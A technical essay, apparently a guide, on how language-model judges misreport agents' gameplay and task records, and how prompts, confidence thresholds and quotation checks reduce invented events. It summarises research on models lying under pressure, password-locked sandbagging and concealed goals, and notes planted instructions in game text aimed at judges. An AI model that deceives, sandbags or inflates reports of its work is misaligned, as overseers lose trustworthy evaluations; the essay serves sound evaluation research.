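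Qwen mostly erred in the other direction. In 71 of its 78 such runs, it accepted a failure as a success, which is closer to invention. In 27 of those the agent had done only part of the task, and in another 27 it had ignored a condition, such as that the car park be the nearest one. In the other 17 the screen only looked right. For example, an agent asked for the cheapest flight reached a page of search results but never identified the cheapest one. More frames can help a judge with events it missed, but they won't show an answer that the agent never gave.

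False successes may be especially harmful when a judge's verdicts are used as rewards to train an agent. In the same paper, an agent trained on verdicts from a rule-based checker completed 54.6% of a set of easy phone tasks. Agents trained on a language model's verdicts completed 45.4% when the judge was GPT-5-mini, 42.6% when it was GPT-5.2 and 39.9% when it was Qwen. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate judges, at 88.8%, but 93.7% of the successes GPT-5.2 reported were real, compared with 80.2% for Qwen. The paper calls this comparison only suggestive, because the agents trained with these two judges tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

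### The agent's own account

Judges that see an agent's reasoning can accept claims that the agent's actions do not support. On phone tasks, judges were about as accurate without the reasoning. With three screenshots per run, adding it raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 87.1% to 88.8% and left Qwen's at 83.8%. If the reasoning has to stay in the record, it should be labeled as the agent's statement and kept separate from the game's output.

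### Choosing a format

The four common record formats fail in different ways. The caption entries draw on NetHack, the log entries on DejaBoom!, the screenshot entries on phone tasks and the video entries on Minecraft.

| Format | What a judge can see | What it is likely to get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Captions | Events that the game announces | Outcomes and causes that a short message omits |
| Structured log with step numbers | Who acted, in what order, and how the game's state changed | Speakers and order in long logs; anything the logger didn't save |
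| Screenshots | Layout and visible state at chosen moments | Changes with no visible trace; earlier events; screens that merely look right |
| Video | Movement, timing and style of play | Events between sampled frames; small items and text |

The phone benchmark allows a rough comparison of text with images. One of its methods relies mainly on a written list of the agent's actions and the elements on each screen. With GPT-5-mini, it was 88.2% accurate, compared with 90.8% for the simple judge with screenshots. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 79.0% and 86.0%. The methods also use different prompts, so the format may not explain the whole difference. A list of screen elements is a poor substitute for a log of the app's internal state, which could have shown that the note was never saved.

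One format can also clarify another. An action may appear in an agent's code only as a click at a pair of coordinates, which is hard to interpret, so *OSWorld-Pro* draws each action on its screenshot for both human and model judges. Showing the pressed keys on each frame of a game recording could help in the same way.

If a game can export its state, a structured log is the best starting point. A log can show that something did not happen, for example that the player's gold stayed at 0, which a caption or a single image usually can't. Images are needed for questions about things the log doesn't record, such as whether a pile of Minecraft blocks looks like a house.

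## Wording the instruction: what asking for honesty changes

Even with a well-prepared record, a judge can report that the player killed a newt when the player only hit it. Motif tried to prevent such reports by asking for an honest and truthful judge. But lying means stating something one believes to be false, and a model that reads "You hit the newt." as a kill is usually making a sincere mistake. An honesty instruction addresses lying and can affect such mistakes only indirectly. The most detailed studies of honesty prompts also measure lying.

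### Lies, lapses and sincere errors

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) counts a statement as a lie if it differs from what the model believes and the model intends someone to accept it as true. If the belief itself is false, the model is inaccurate, which is a separate failing. Researchers still debate whether models believe things in the human sense, so the benchmark defines a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a false one, provided that its answers to related questions agree.

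A developer can run much the same test on a judge that has reported a dead newt. In a new conversation, the developer shows the model the same record and asks in several ways whether the newt died. If the model keeps answering yes, the report was a sincere error, and a more honest judge would repeat it. If the model answers that the record doesn't show a death, something in the original prompt, such as a request for an exciting summary, probably caused the false report. If the answers vary, the model has no settled belief to be honest about.

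Anthropic researchers Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) define lying more broadly in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite*. Their definition doesn't require an intent to deceive, or even awareness of the falsehood at the time. It covers a model that gets confused and states the opposite of a fact it generally knows, but not one that is consistently wrong about the fact.

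That definition would count some of a judge's mistakes as lies, but "lapse" is a better word for failing to use knowledge the model has. Motif's judge, for example, treated "a staircase up" as a way deeper into the dungeon. That was a lapse if the same model answers correctly when asked where a staircase up leads. Many invented events may also be lapses, because a model that reports gold can often see that there is none when someone quotes the five entries back to it. An instruction might prevent lapses, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks or an event that the record omits.

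### How the wording could help, and how it could backfire

An honesty instruction may permit the judge to abstain, as Motif's seems to do for questions the model can't answer, but the answer format also has to allow abstention. ONI's request for single messages didn't, so even a judge that followed the system prompt had to label every message as helpful or unhelpful.

The wording may also direct the judge's attention to the record, but this is less certain because "truthful" doesn't specify what the judge should be truthful about. A judge that fills a gap in the record with what usually happens in NetHack may still be following the instruction, so a sentence that mentions the record is clearer.

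Sometimes the improvement comes from removing a worse prompt, not from the honesty wording. A developer might replace "You are an enthusiastic commentator" with "You are an honest judge" and see fewer invented fights, but "You are a judge" might have worked just as well.

The word "helpful", which Motif's prompt uses alongside "honest", could have the opposite effect if the model interprets it as an instruction to answer every question. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), an OpenAI study published in *Nature*, shows how strong a push towards answering can be. It tested models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first with no added instruction and then with an instruction never to abstain.

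| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, none added | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, never abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, none added | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, never abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

The instruction raised GPT-5-mini's correct answers by about 6 points and its wrong answers by 56. It barely changed o4-mini, which answered nearly everything anyway. "Helpful" is a much milder word than "never abstain", and these questions test memory rather than the reading of a record. But a judge that must give a verdict on every message is in a similar position to GPT-5-mini under the second instruction.

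A judge that reports only what it is sure of will also leave out some events that did happen. The same study tested a cautious procedure in which a model answers twice, compares the two answers, and abstains if they disagree. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%, but correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. With Claude Opus 4.5, wrong answers fell from 30% to 20% and correct ones from 37% to 34%. For a gameplay judge, the lost correct answers would be missed events, which a count of invented events alone would not include.

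### Honesty prompts tested on lies

Ren and colleagues built their benchmark to separate lying from ignorance. It has 1,500 examples, each based on a checkable fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt puts pressure on the model by giving it a task where a false answer would be useful, such as writing campaign material. Neutral prompts then ask for the same fact three times, with two more indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. Another language model extracts the answer from each response, and a program compares the answers. The benchmark counts a lie if the model answers the neutral prompts consistently but contradicts that answer under pressure.

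The automatic result agreed with the researchers' hand labels 86.4% of the time on a set of 150 examples. Among ten prominent models of early 2025, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest.

Ren and colleagues tested an honesty instruction by adding a short text before the existing system prompt. The text told the model that it was a helpful assistant and asked it to respond "in a way that is honest and truthful". Honesty rose by 12.2% for Llama 2 7B and by 8.8% for Llama 2 13B. Training the models to adjust their internal activations raised it by 6.6% and 13.1% respectively, but neither method came close to eliminating lies.

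The instruction in this test is worded much like Motif's, and the models are smaller members of the family that supplied Motif's judge. But the benchmark measures lying under pressure, so a model that sincerely states a false belief counts as honest. The honesty score is also the share of examples without a lie, so a model can raise it by dodging the question. Some of the gain from the instruction may have come from evasive answers, which in a judge would be abstentions.

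A gameplay judge is usually under much less pressure than these models. Motif did not ask for a flattering report. The MASK result would apply better to a judge that writes promotional summaries, or to one that grades its own developer's agent with a prompt that makes clear which result the developer wants.

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues compared a wider range of techniques in five settings where Claude models gave false answers despite apparently knowing better. One setting used part of MASK. In another, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user seemed to have harmful plans. The other three used models that researchers had trained to do badly at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password, to hide a coded instruction, or to conceal a goal.

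Without intervention, the models were honest 27% of the time on average. Further training on examples of honest answers raised this to 52%, and adding an honesty prompt to the trained model raised it to 65%. Prompts also helped models without honesty training, although results varied greatly between settings. The model with a concealed goal was honest 36% of the time after honesty training, but only 10% of the time with prompting.

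Some of the prompts would not suit a judge. One describes an assistant that is completely honest about its "true intentions, thoughts, and motivations", which matter little in a report on NetHack. Another, the best technique that used prompting alone, shows the model 128 sample conversations in which it is asked about deceptive goals. A third starts the model's answer for it, with words that include "Ah yes, I know the true and honest answer." That opening suits a model that is withholding information. A judge given an empty message has nothing to reveal, so the same words would push it to invent an event.

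The study's method of measuring honesty also limits what it can show about mistakes. In the multiple-choice and password settings, the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly at least 75% of the time under normal conditions. They needed this filter to tell lies from ignorance, but it removes most of the questions on which a model would make a sincere error.

Another experiment by Wang, Treutlein and colleagues is more encouraging for lapses. They quoted the models' answers back to them and asked whether the answers contained anything false. They scored the results with AUROC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer. A score of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Simply asking gave an average of 0.82, and the best combination of training and prompting gave 0.88. Quoting the conversation as a text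 to examine worked better than asking a follow-up question such as "Did you lie?" A developer could check a judge's report the same way, by giving it to the model in a new conversation along with the gameplay record.

### Honest roles and expert roles

Motif's system prompt also assigns the model a role, and roles can change what a model will state. Several MASK prompts use roles this way. In one, the model plays a presidential campaign staffer who has to persuade voters by phone.

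Wang, Treutlein and colleagues tried the reverse by training a separate "honest-only" character, called up by a special marker in the prompt. They hoped it would share the normal assistant's knowledge but not its dishonesty. It did no better than ordinary honesty training. The models still sometimes lied in this character, and the training also made the normal assistant more honest, so the two were never fully separate. An honest role therefore seems to shift a model's general behaviour a little rather than switch on a reliably honest mode.

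Telling a gameplay judge "You are an expert NetHack player" may make it rely even more on its knowledge of the game and less on the record. An experiment on honesty should therefore leave the word "expert" out of the honest role and test it separately.

### Warning prompts tested on errors

Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* (2025) describes a larger test of whether a short instruction reduces errors. Researchers hid incorrect medical details in questions to chatbots, which often repeated the false details and confidently explained them. A brief warning in the prompt reduced this substantially.

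The figures here come from Respan, a software vendor that summarises the study. The researchers wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one made-up detail, such as a laboratory test or a condition that doesn't exist, and gave them to six models. The models accepted the false detail in 65.9% of cases by default and in 44.2% with a one-line warning, a reduction of about a third. Changing the temperature didn't help. In a follow-up with the same method, GPT-5 accepted the false detail in 65% of cases by default, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o.

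This study measures factual error, and in one respect that is the opposite of testing faithfulness, because the false detail was in the text the models received and a model that repeated it was faithful to that text. A medical assistant should doubt the text it is given, but a gameplay judge normally has to accept it. If an entry reads "You swap places with your kitten.", the judge should treat the kitten as real. The result applies better to misleading questions. If a user asks how the player defeated a guard who was never defeated, the question contains a false detail, as the study's text did, and a warning might help the judge reject it.

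Classifying a supplied text is much closer to judging a record. *Bridging the computational-experimental gap* used a language model to sort research abstracts by whether they supported a possible treatment for Alzheimer's disease. Its "context-only" prompt was meant to stop the model from going beyond the abstract. In a random sample of 50 classifications, the model agreed with human experts on 82%. In the other nine, the experts saw weak or indirect support for the treatment and the model answered "neutral". It never classified a clearly negative or unrelated abstract as support.

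The researchers credit the prompt for the lack of fabrications, but they checked only one prompt against experts, and a different one might also have produced none on the same abstracts. Finding none in 50 is also compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 6%. The check covers only the labels, so it would miss an invented finding in the model's reasoning unless that finding changed the verdict. Still, the results show no invented support and a fair amount of missed real support, as one would expect from a cautious judge.

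In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) classify errors in summaries of medical consultations. They check whether a summary is faithful to the conversation, much as a model's account of gameplay can be checked against the game log.

Results from one model may not hold for another, so a developer who copies Motif's prompt for a newer model has to test it again. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (2025) reports that better-structured prompts significantly reduced hallucination in its experiments, especially in models that are sensitive to prompting. Chain-of-thought prompting usually helped, but not in every case, and some errors came from the model itself and persisted across prompts. Motif's judge wrote out its reasoning and still misread a staircase and a wall.

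### Stating how sure the judge should be

An explicit confidence threshold specifies how much doubt is too much, which "be truthful" does not. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the preprint that preceded the *Nature* study, proposes adding the threshold, t, and the scoring rule to each question. A correct answer gets 1 point, "I don't know" gets 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

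The rule follows from a short calculation. Suppose the judge thinks that a claim has a probability p of being right. Making the claim earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying this by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t. The average is therefore above zero only when p is greater than t, so to score highest, a judge should make a claim only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. The table applies this rule to a judge with 80% confidence that the newt died.

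| Threshold | Cost of a wrong claim | Average score for claiming at 80% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | Claim |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | Claim |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | Abstain |

The preprint gives the penalty at a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 0.75/0.25 = 3. The *Nature* version corrects the figure to 3.

Giving the judge partial credit for abstaining, instead of deducting points for errors, can create the same incentive. If a correct answer earns one point, abstaining earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns nothing, a claim is again worthwhile only above 75% confidence. The *Nature* study used this version because it seemed easier to understand, and a small comparison suggested that the two versions work about equally well.

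The study tested four models on SimpleQA, with and without the rule in the prompt. The table shows their average scores when a wrong answer loses 1 point, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. The last column adds the procedure of answering twice and abstaining if the answers disagree.

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, two answers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
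| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule raised every model's score, though only slightly for Gemini. The models also abstained more as the threshold rose. These results are better evidence of how a prompt affects error than anything in the studies of lying, because the questions were the same in each condition and nothing in the task encouraged lying.

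However, the models did not abstain nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero when two answers were not compared, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three in four of the answers they gave were correct. A judge told to report only what it is 75% sure of may therefore be right less than 75% of the time. SimpleQA is hard and tests memory, and models may be better at assessing their confidence about five short messages in front of them, but a developer would have to check that against ground truth.

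For a gameplay judge, the wording could be: "Report an event only if you are more than 75% sure that the record shows it. A correct report earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 3, and 'cannot tell' earns 0." Without the phrase "that the record shows it", a judge could be 90% sure that a newt died, and so report it, simply because newts usually die.

The threshold should apply to each claim, not to the whole report. If a judge makes 20 independent claims and each is 98% likely to be correct, the chance that all of them are correct is only about 67%. A threshold of 0.75 for the whole report would therefore require the judge to withhold a report that is almost entirely correct.

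A developer can also collect the judge's confidence separately and apply the threshold in ordinary code. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) contains a prompt that could serve as a template. The prompt gives a language model a question and the model's earlier answer, and the model must choose one of ten confidence levels without explaining its choice. The levels run from "No chance" (a probability below 0.1) to "Almost certain" (above 0.9). The developer can then change the threshold without running the judge again. A threshold of 0.7 or 0.8 is more practical than 0.75, which falls in the middle of the "Very good chance" level (0.7 to 0.8).

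The judge's stated confidence also needs checking. If it labels 100 claims "Highly likely" (0.8 to 0.9), between 80 and 90 of them should turn out to be supported. But a judge can pass this check and still be bad at judging. In an example from the *Nature* study, a model that is always wrong and always gives its confidence as 0% would pass perfectly.

The right threshold depends on the consequences of a mistake. A judge that supplies rewards should probably have a high one, because false successes can harm training. A judge that suggests moments for a human to review can have a low one, since the human can quickly dismiss a false lead but will never see an event that the judge left out.

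### Five prompts for the same records

Motif doesn't test the parts of its prompt separately. A developer can test them by giving the same judge the same records under five prompts.

| Prompt | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Neutral | "You will read the record of a NetHack game. Describe what the player did, then answer the questions." |
| Honest role alone | The neutral text, preceded by "You are an honest and truthful judge of NetHack play." |
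| Record alone | The neutral text, followed by "Use only the record. Do not report an event unless an entry shows it." |
| Permission to abstain alone | The neutral text, followed by "You may answer 'cannot tell' to any question." |
| All together | The neutral text with all three additions |

Everything else must stay the same, including the model, temperature and question order. Each ingredient must also appear only in its own prompt and in the combined one. Motif's request would spoil the comparison because it already limits the judge to the messages and allows "none" as an answer. A developer who changed only the system prompt would be testing the honest role on a judge that already had the other two ingredients.

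The questions should include some that the record answers and some that it doesn't. The five-entry record lends itself to three:

- "Did the player change places with the kitten?" The record shows this, so an answer of "no" or "cannot tell" is a missed event.
- "Did the player pick up gold?" No entry mentions gold, so "yes" is an invented event.
- "Did the player kill the newt?" The record shows a hit and no outcome, so "yes" is a misread event and "cannot tell" is correct.

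The judge must be able to answer the newt question correctly even when the prompt doesn't mention "cannot tell". With free-text answers, it can write that the record doesn't show what happened to the newt, whereas a form that accepts only "yes" or "no" would force it to make a mistake.

The test should also include some empty messages and a few questions with a false assumption, such as the one about the guard. One hundred records under five prompts produce 500 reports, which take about eight hours to read at a minute each. The reader shouldn't know which prompt produced which report. Because every prompt gets the same records, the developer can compare the reports record by record, which makes real differences easier to detect than with separate samples.

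If the honest role does no better than the neutral prompt while "use only the record" removes most invented events, the developer has no reason to attribute the improvement to the appeal to honesty. If permission to abstain reduces invented events but the judge also starts answering "cannot tell" about the kitten, it has become more cautious but no more accurate at reading the record. The three ingredients may also have a large effect only when combined, for example if the judge needs both a rule about the record and an acceptable answer when the rule leaves it with nothing to report. In that case, the next step is to remove one ingredient at a time from the combined prompt.

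A single-sentence instruction can also succeed or fail because of its exact wording. Testing two versions of each instruction, and repeating the comparison on a second model, would show whether the result depends on the idea or the phrasing. Motif's system prompt could be a sixth condition, run once as published and once without the word "helpful".

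## Making the judge point to its evidence

An instruction such as "Use only the record" helps only if the judge follows it. A developer can instead require the judge to quote the record for every event it reports, and use ordinary code to check that each quotation appears there. A judge that reports gold must then quote the message that announced it, and the five-entry record has no such message. The check works the same way whether the judge is lying or mistaken.

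### List, quote, verify

The judge first lists what happened, giving each event a step number and the exact text of the entry that shows it. A program checks that the text appears at that step. A language model then checks, in a new conversation, whether the entry supports the claim. Only events that pass both checks are included in the prompt for the verdict.

```
events = judge("List what the player did. For each event, give the
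                step number and the full text of the entry.", record)
kept = []
for event in events:
    entry = record[event.step]
    if event.quote is empty or event.quote != entry:
        continue                            # fails the quotation check
    if checker("Does this entry show that this happened?",
               event.claim, entry) != "yes":
        continue                            # fails the support check
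    kept.append(event)
verdict = judge("Answer from these events only, or say 'cannot tell'.",
                question, kept)
```

The table runs the procedure on the five-entry record. The judge's quotations are made up, like the record itself.

| Claim | Step and quotation | Quotation check | Support check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed the newt | 2, "You hit the newt." | Pass | Fail: a hit is not a kill |
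| Picked up gold | 3, "$ - 3 gold pieces." | Fail: step 3 has no message | Not reached |
| Walked into rock | 4, "It's solid stone." | Pass | Pass, if the checker knows the message |
| Changed places with the kitten | 5, "You swap places with your kitten." | Pass | Pass |

The code rejects the claim about gold without knowing anything about NetHack. It can't reject the claim that the newt died, because "You hit the newt." is the entry at step 2, so that claim goes on to the support check. The claim about gold would have gone there too if the judge had quoted a real entry for it, such as the one about the jackal corpse. But it should be easier to reject a claim about gold next to a sentence about a corpse than in the middle of a fluent summary.

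Legal citations fail in the same two ways. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of errors by AI agents working on Chinese law, gives an example of each. The first is a citation to Article 1300 of the Civil Code, which has only 1,260 articles. In the second, an agent cites Article 1062, which covers joint marital property, for joint marital debts. A checker can catch the first error by looking up the article number but has to read the article to catch the second.

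Rejecting the newt claim also discards a real event, because the player did hit the newt. Without the hit, the run may no longer have the two interactions that *PlaySuite* requires for level 1. The checker should therefore be able to propose a corrected claim, "hit the newt", which then goes through both checks like any other claim.

### Making the quotation check strict

The code has to reject empty quotations explicitly, because step 3 has no message and an empty quotation for it would match the record exactly. The comparison can ignore differences in capitalization and spacing, but not in words or numbers.

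The judge should quote the whole entry, because quoting only part of it can mislead. Zhou and colleagues list out-of-context quotation as a separate error. In their example, an agent quotes the rule for when a loan contract is formed but omits that it applies only "between natural persons".

Whole entries also help distinguish game events from text that players write themselves. In NetHack, a hero can write in the dust, and the game displays the words to anyone who reads them later. If an agent wrote "You kill the newt!", the sentence would appear in the record, but the full entry would show that it was only writing. Such text could also contain instructions to the judge. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026), a study of how to evaluate agents that use tools, the prompt tells the judge to treat everything in the record as evidence and never to follow instructions found there.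 A gameplay judge needs the same rule wherever players or characters can type freely.

An agent's account of its own play is another poor source of quotations. *EVIDENT* (2026), which evaluates agents that operate graphical interfaces, doesn't accept an agent's thoughts as evidence unless the screen shows the same information. If each log line has a source tag, the program can enforce this by accepting quotations only from lines the game produced.

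For screenshots, which contain no entries to compare, the judge in *EVIDENT* starts by listing what is visible, including text, prices, icons and selected buttons. At this stage it may not decide whether the agent succeeded or infer anything hidden. It then matches claims to the list. This order makes it harder for an expected verdict to influence the evidence, but the model can still list things that were never on the screen. Code can confirm that the screenshot exists and, with text recognition, that quoted words appear in it, but it can't easily confirm what a shape represents, for example that it is a newt.

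### How far to trust the support check

The support check relies on a language model, so it makes mistakes too. *EG-GRPO* (2026), a method for training search agents, includes a small test of a similar check. Human reviewers judged whether the retrieved text supported each of 67 claims from 10 searches, and the model agreed with them on 61 (91.0%). With so few claims, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 96%. The overall figure also doesn't separate claims wrongly accepted from claims wrongly rejected.

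Even a check with that accuracy would be useful. Suppose 100 events pass the quotation check and 10 of them are misread. A checker that is right 91% of the time, on both misread and correct events, would let through about one misread event and 82 correct ones. The share of misread events would fall from 10% to about 1%, but the checker would also reject about eight correct events.

LexAgentHallu uses a checklist of narrower questions. Its judge answers yes or no on whether each error is present and marks the part of the agent's run that contains it. Each of seven prompts covers one family of errors. When three legal experts reviewed 1,395 of the judge's decisions, the judge agreed with them 86.90% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 95.07% of the time. These figures are for the yes-or-no answers and don't measure how often the judge marked the right passage.

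An error rate of that size matters more when a single flag is enough to count a whole run as faulty. Zhou and colleagues report that even the best system hallucinated at least once in 89.0% of its runs, but the taxonomy has 27 kinds of error. A judge that wrongly flagged each kind 5% of the time, independently of the others, would find at least one error in 75% of flawless runs. The same caution applies to their finding that 68% of correct answers, on average, came with a legal error somewhere in the reasoning.

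Zhang and colleagues also checked the MIRAGE-Bench judge against human labels on 160 samples. The judge identifies what makes the situation risky, then scores the agent's action as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated and writes a justification.

| Judge | Agreement with human labels | Accuracy on hallucinated actions |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 75.6% | 78.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.9% | 89.5% |
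| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.9% | 80.6% |

The paper calls this strong alignment, although nearly a quarter of the verdicts differ from the human label. The benchmark's own judge is o4-mini, which did worst on both measures. In two more runs at a higher temperature, o4-mini repeated its original verdict 84.9% and 81.9% of the time, which measures its stability rather than its accuracy. A written justification is also weaker than a quotation, because it can describe an event that never happened and still sound reasonable.

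Splitting a report into claims doesn't make the checker better. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six ways of detecting hallucinations in 600 answers from four small models. One was a judge that scored each answer by the share of its claims that were unsupported. The report on the five-entry record would score 0.5 by that formula, because two of its four claims are unsupported. The judge scored correct answers slightly worse than incorrect ones, and even after Cherif reversed its scores, its AUROC was only 0.510, where 0.5 is guesswork. An entailment model, which is trained to decide whether one text follows from another, reached 0.584. Asking the models to rate their own confidence did best, at 0.688.

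These results are a poor guide to how a strong gameplay judge would perform. Cherif ran all the language models on one 16-gigabyte graphics card, so the judge was probably small too. The questions also mainly tested general knowledge and reasoning, whereas a gameplay checker is given the relevant entry. Adding the game's state to each entry, as in the expanded version of the five-entry record, would help the checker further.

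### Claims that something never happened

No single entry can show that the player never picked up gold. The judge would have to search the whole record, and the developer would need to know that it had done so. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) presents a scoring system for this problem in office work. The system uses code instead of a judge to compare an agent's answer with the known facts and to check which documents the agent searched and opened. For questions about whether something happened, it lists the places a proper search must cover. The answer counts for 30% of the score and the search for 70%.

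In one case, an agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had to determine whether anyone had created a certain page in a company's internal wiki on 2 March 2026. The page existed, but the agent answered that it didn't. It had never opened the page, which was one of 11 documents on the list. Its answer scored 0 and its search 0.273, for a total of 0.191.

Flynt then gave the question and the agent's written answer to two language models. Kimi-K2.6 scored the answer 0.90 and ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85. Kimi praised the agent for checking "all Confluence activity on that date", but the agent never ran that search of the wiki.

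The comparison is uneven because the code had access to the log of the agent's searches and the judges didn't, so a judge with the log might not have made the same mistake. It still shows how convincing an unsupported answer can be, and that a judge can't verify a search from the agent's description of it. If the judges had needed to quote the log entry in which the agent opened the page, they would have had nothing to quote. Flynt describes such failures as common, but reports judges' scores for only this one answer.

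To check a game record for an event, the developer needs a list of the messages that would report it and a program that searches every step for them. In the five-entry record, no message mentions gold. But most NetHack screens show no message, so the absence of one is weaker evidence than a running log of the hero's gold. If the log has gaps, the right answer is "cannot tell".

*GroundEval* also has rules for claims about knowledge and causes, which are useful for explaining play. One rejects evidence from after the time in question. If a judge claims that the hero went east at step 1 to reach the kitten, it can't cite the swap at step 5 as proof that the player already knew where the kitten was. Another accepts a causal claim only if the two events share an identifier, such as a ticket number, because events that happen close together may be unrelated. A game log could provide such identifiers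 by numbering its monsters. Otherwise, a judge could quote a hit on one newt and the death of another and conclude that the hit caused the death.

### Events missing from the list or the record

Neither check can find an event that the judge never listed, such as the jackal corpse. One remedy is to require a line for every step, even if it reads "nothing relevant", and have a program check that no step is missing. This would be slow for a game of tens of thousands of turns. For a game that long, code could instead pick out the steps where health, inventory or dungeon level changed, and ask the judge about any it skipped.

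*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues that when the record lacks the evidence, a judge limited to the supplied text must fall back on its prior expectations. The paper says the judge should therefore be able to reopen files, query the state of the environment or repeat important steps. If it can't, it should abstain. The prompt in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* requires the judge to decide whether the evidence is sufficient before it gives a verdict. If the evidence is insufficient, the only permitted verdict is "abstain", and a program can reject any answer that breaks this rule.

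In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) went further and put the judge inside the game. The judge plays one member of a family of five in their life simulation. It tests the others against 32 human-written criteria, such as whether a character who is asked for coffee fetches it. Read-only tools let the judge inspect the scene, nearby characters and recent events. To pass or fail a character, the judge must cite the identifier of at least one event that it didn't produce itself, and a promise to fetch the coffee isn't enough.

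Ryu and colleagues compared this judge with two that worked from recorded sessions. One read the log and gave its verdicts, and the other could search the log and reread events. All three used GPT-5.4-mini.

| Judge | Gave a pass or fail | Matched the human label | Passes identified | Failures identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the log | 56% | 33% | 64% | 8% |
| Searched the log | 54% | 40% | 51% | 32% |
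| Took part in the game | 92% | 70% | 82% | 60% |

When the judge searched the log, it identified 46 of 144 failures, up from 12, but 58 of 114 passes, down from 73. This suggests that looking up evidence makes a judge less likely to give a pass, which is what a developer worried about invented successes would want.

The large gain from letting the judge take part is harder to interpret. Many of the situations, such as an insult or a broken promise, seldom arise unless someone causes them. A judge can reasonably answer "insufficient evidence" about a log without an insult, but the comparison counts that answer as wrong. The prompt for scoring the participating judge's evidence also includes an instruction to choose the nearer of pass and fail when the evidence is weak. The scoring rules shared by all three judges don't include this instruction, so it may account for some of the extra verdicts.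 Even the participating judge matched people only 33% of the time on criteria about memory, where the evidence was spread over a long history.

### When to use a program instead

The developer doesn't need a judge for questions that code can answer from the game's state, such as how much gold the hero has, how deep the hero went and whether the hero survived. Ryu and colleagues recommend keeping direct measures such as score, survival and completion time as the primary ones where they exist, and using their judge for behaviour that those measures don't cover.

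*OpenComputer* (2026), which builds test environments for agents that use software, compared the two approaches on 120 completed tasks. Its judge first picked the steps most likely to contain evidence for each criterion, then examined the screenshots from those steps and could request more. The program inspected the state of the application after the agent finished.

| Evaluator | Matched the human verdict on the task | Matched on individual checklist items |
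|---|---|---|
| Program | 113 of 120 (94.2%) | 97.3% |
| Language model judge | 95 of 120 (79.2%) | 92.2% |

The judge was right about most items, but one wrong item can change the verdict on a whole task. It was at a disadvantage partly because it was shown only a narrow window of the terminal and had to infer the rest.

A program can also check the wrong thing, as NetHack's test for finding the Oracle did when it accepted a hallucinated one. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a similar case in software, where an agent's solution earned the reward but broke a stated condition of the task. The paper's verifier uses language models to extract claims and review evidence, and ordinary code to control the order of the work, assemble the verdict and list anything unresolved. On 445 recorded runs of command-line tasks, it agreed with the official results more often than the best judge it was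 compared with. For the solution that broke the task's condition, it produced a test that anyone could run to see the solution fail.

For a game, the same division of labour would leave gold, kills and depth to code, and give the judge questions that can't be answered from the game state, such as whether the player explored carefully or why a fight went badly. The judge would still have to quote the entries behind its answer.

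## Building ground truth from the game

Requiring a judge to quote the record ties its claims to that record, but a developer still needs ground truth to find out how many false claims get past the checks and whether the record matches the game. The table lists the usual sources for deciding whether an event happened, from strongest to weakest.

| Source | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
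|---|---|---|
| Engine state and event logs | What changed, when, and sometimes who caused it | Intentions; anything the game doesn't save |
| A validator written for one task | Whether the task's stated goal was met | How the agent met it; cases the rule's author didn't foresee |
| Scores and achievements | Whether the player reached a total or a milestone | Which events led there |
| Human labels | Quality, style and apparent intent | Events the labellers couldn't see |

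For a question such as whether the player explored carefully, the order is no help, because only people can answer it.

### What NetHack's observations can settle

The engine is the program that runs the game, and its state is everything it holds in memory, including the true kind and position of every monster. An event log can be even better than the state because it can include causes. If a newt dies, two snapshots of the state would show only that it is gone. But the engine determines which blow killed the newt, so a developer who can modify the game can make it log the victim and the killer.

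The NetHack Learning Environment exposes less than this. Its observations include the map, message and inventory, along with the hero's current gold, experience and depth. Klissarov and colleagues note that they also include the hero's position and health. A program can compare these values before and after each keypress.

| Change between two steps | What follows | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
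| Depth goes from 1 to 2 | The hero is one level deeper | Whether the hero took the stairs or fell through a trapdoor |
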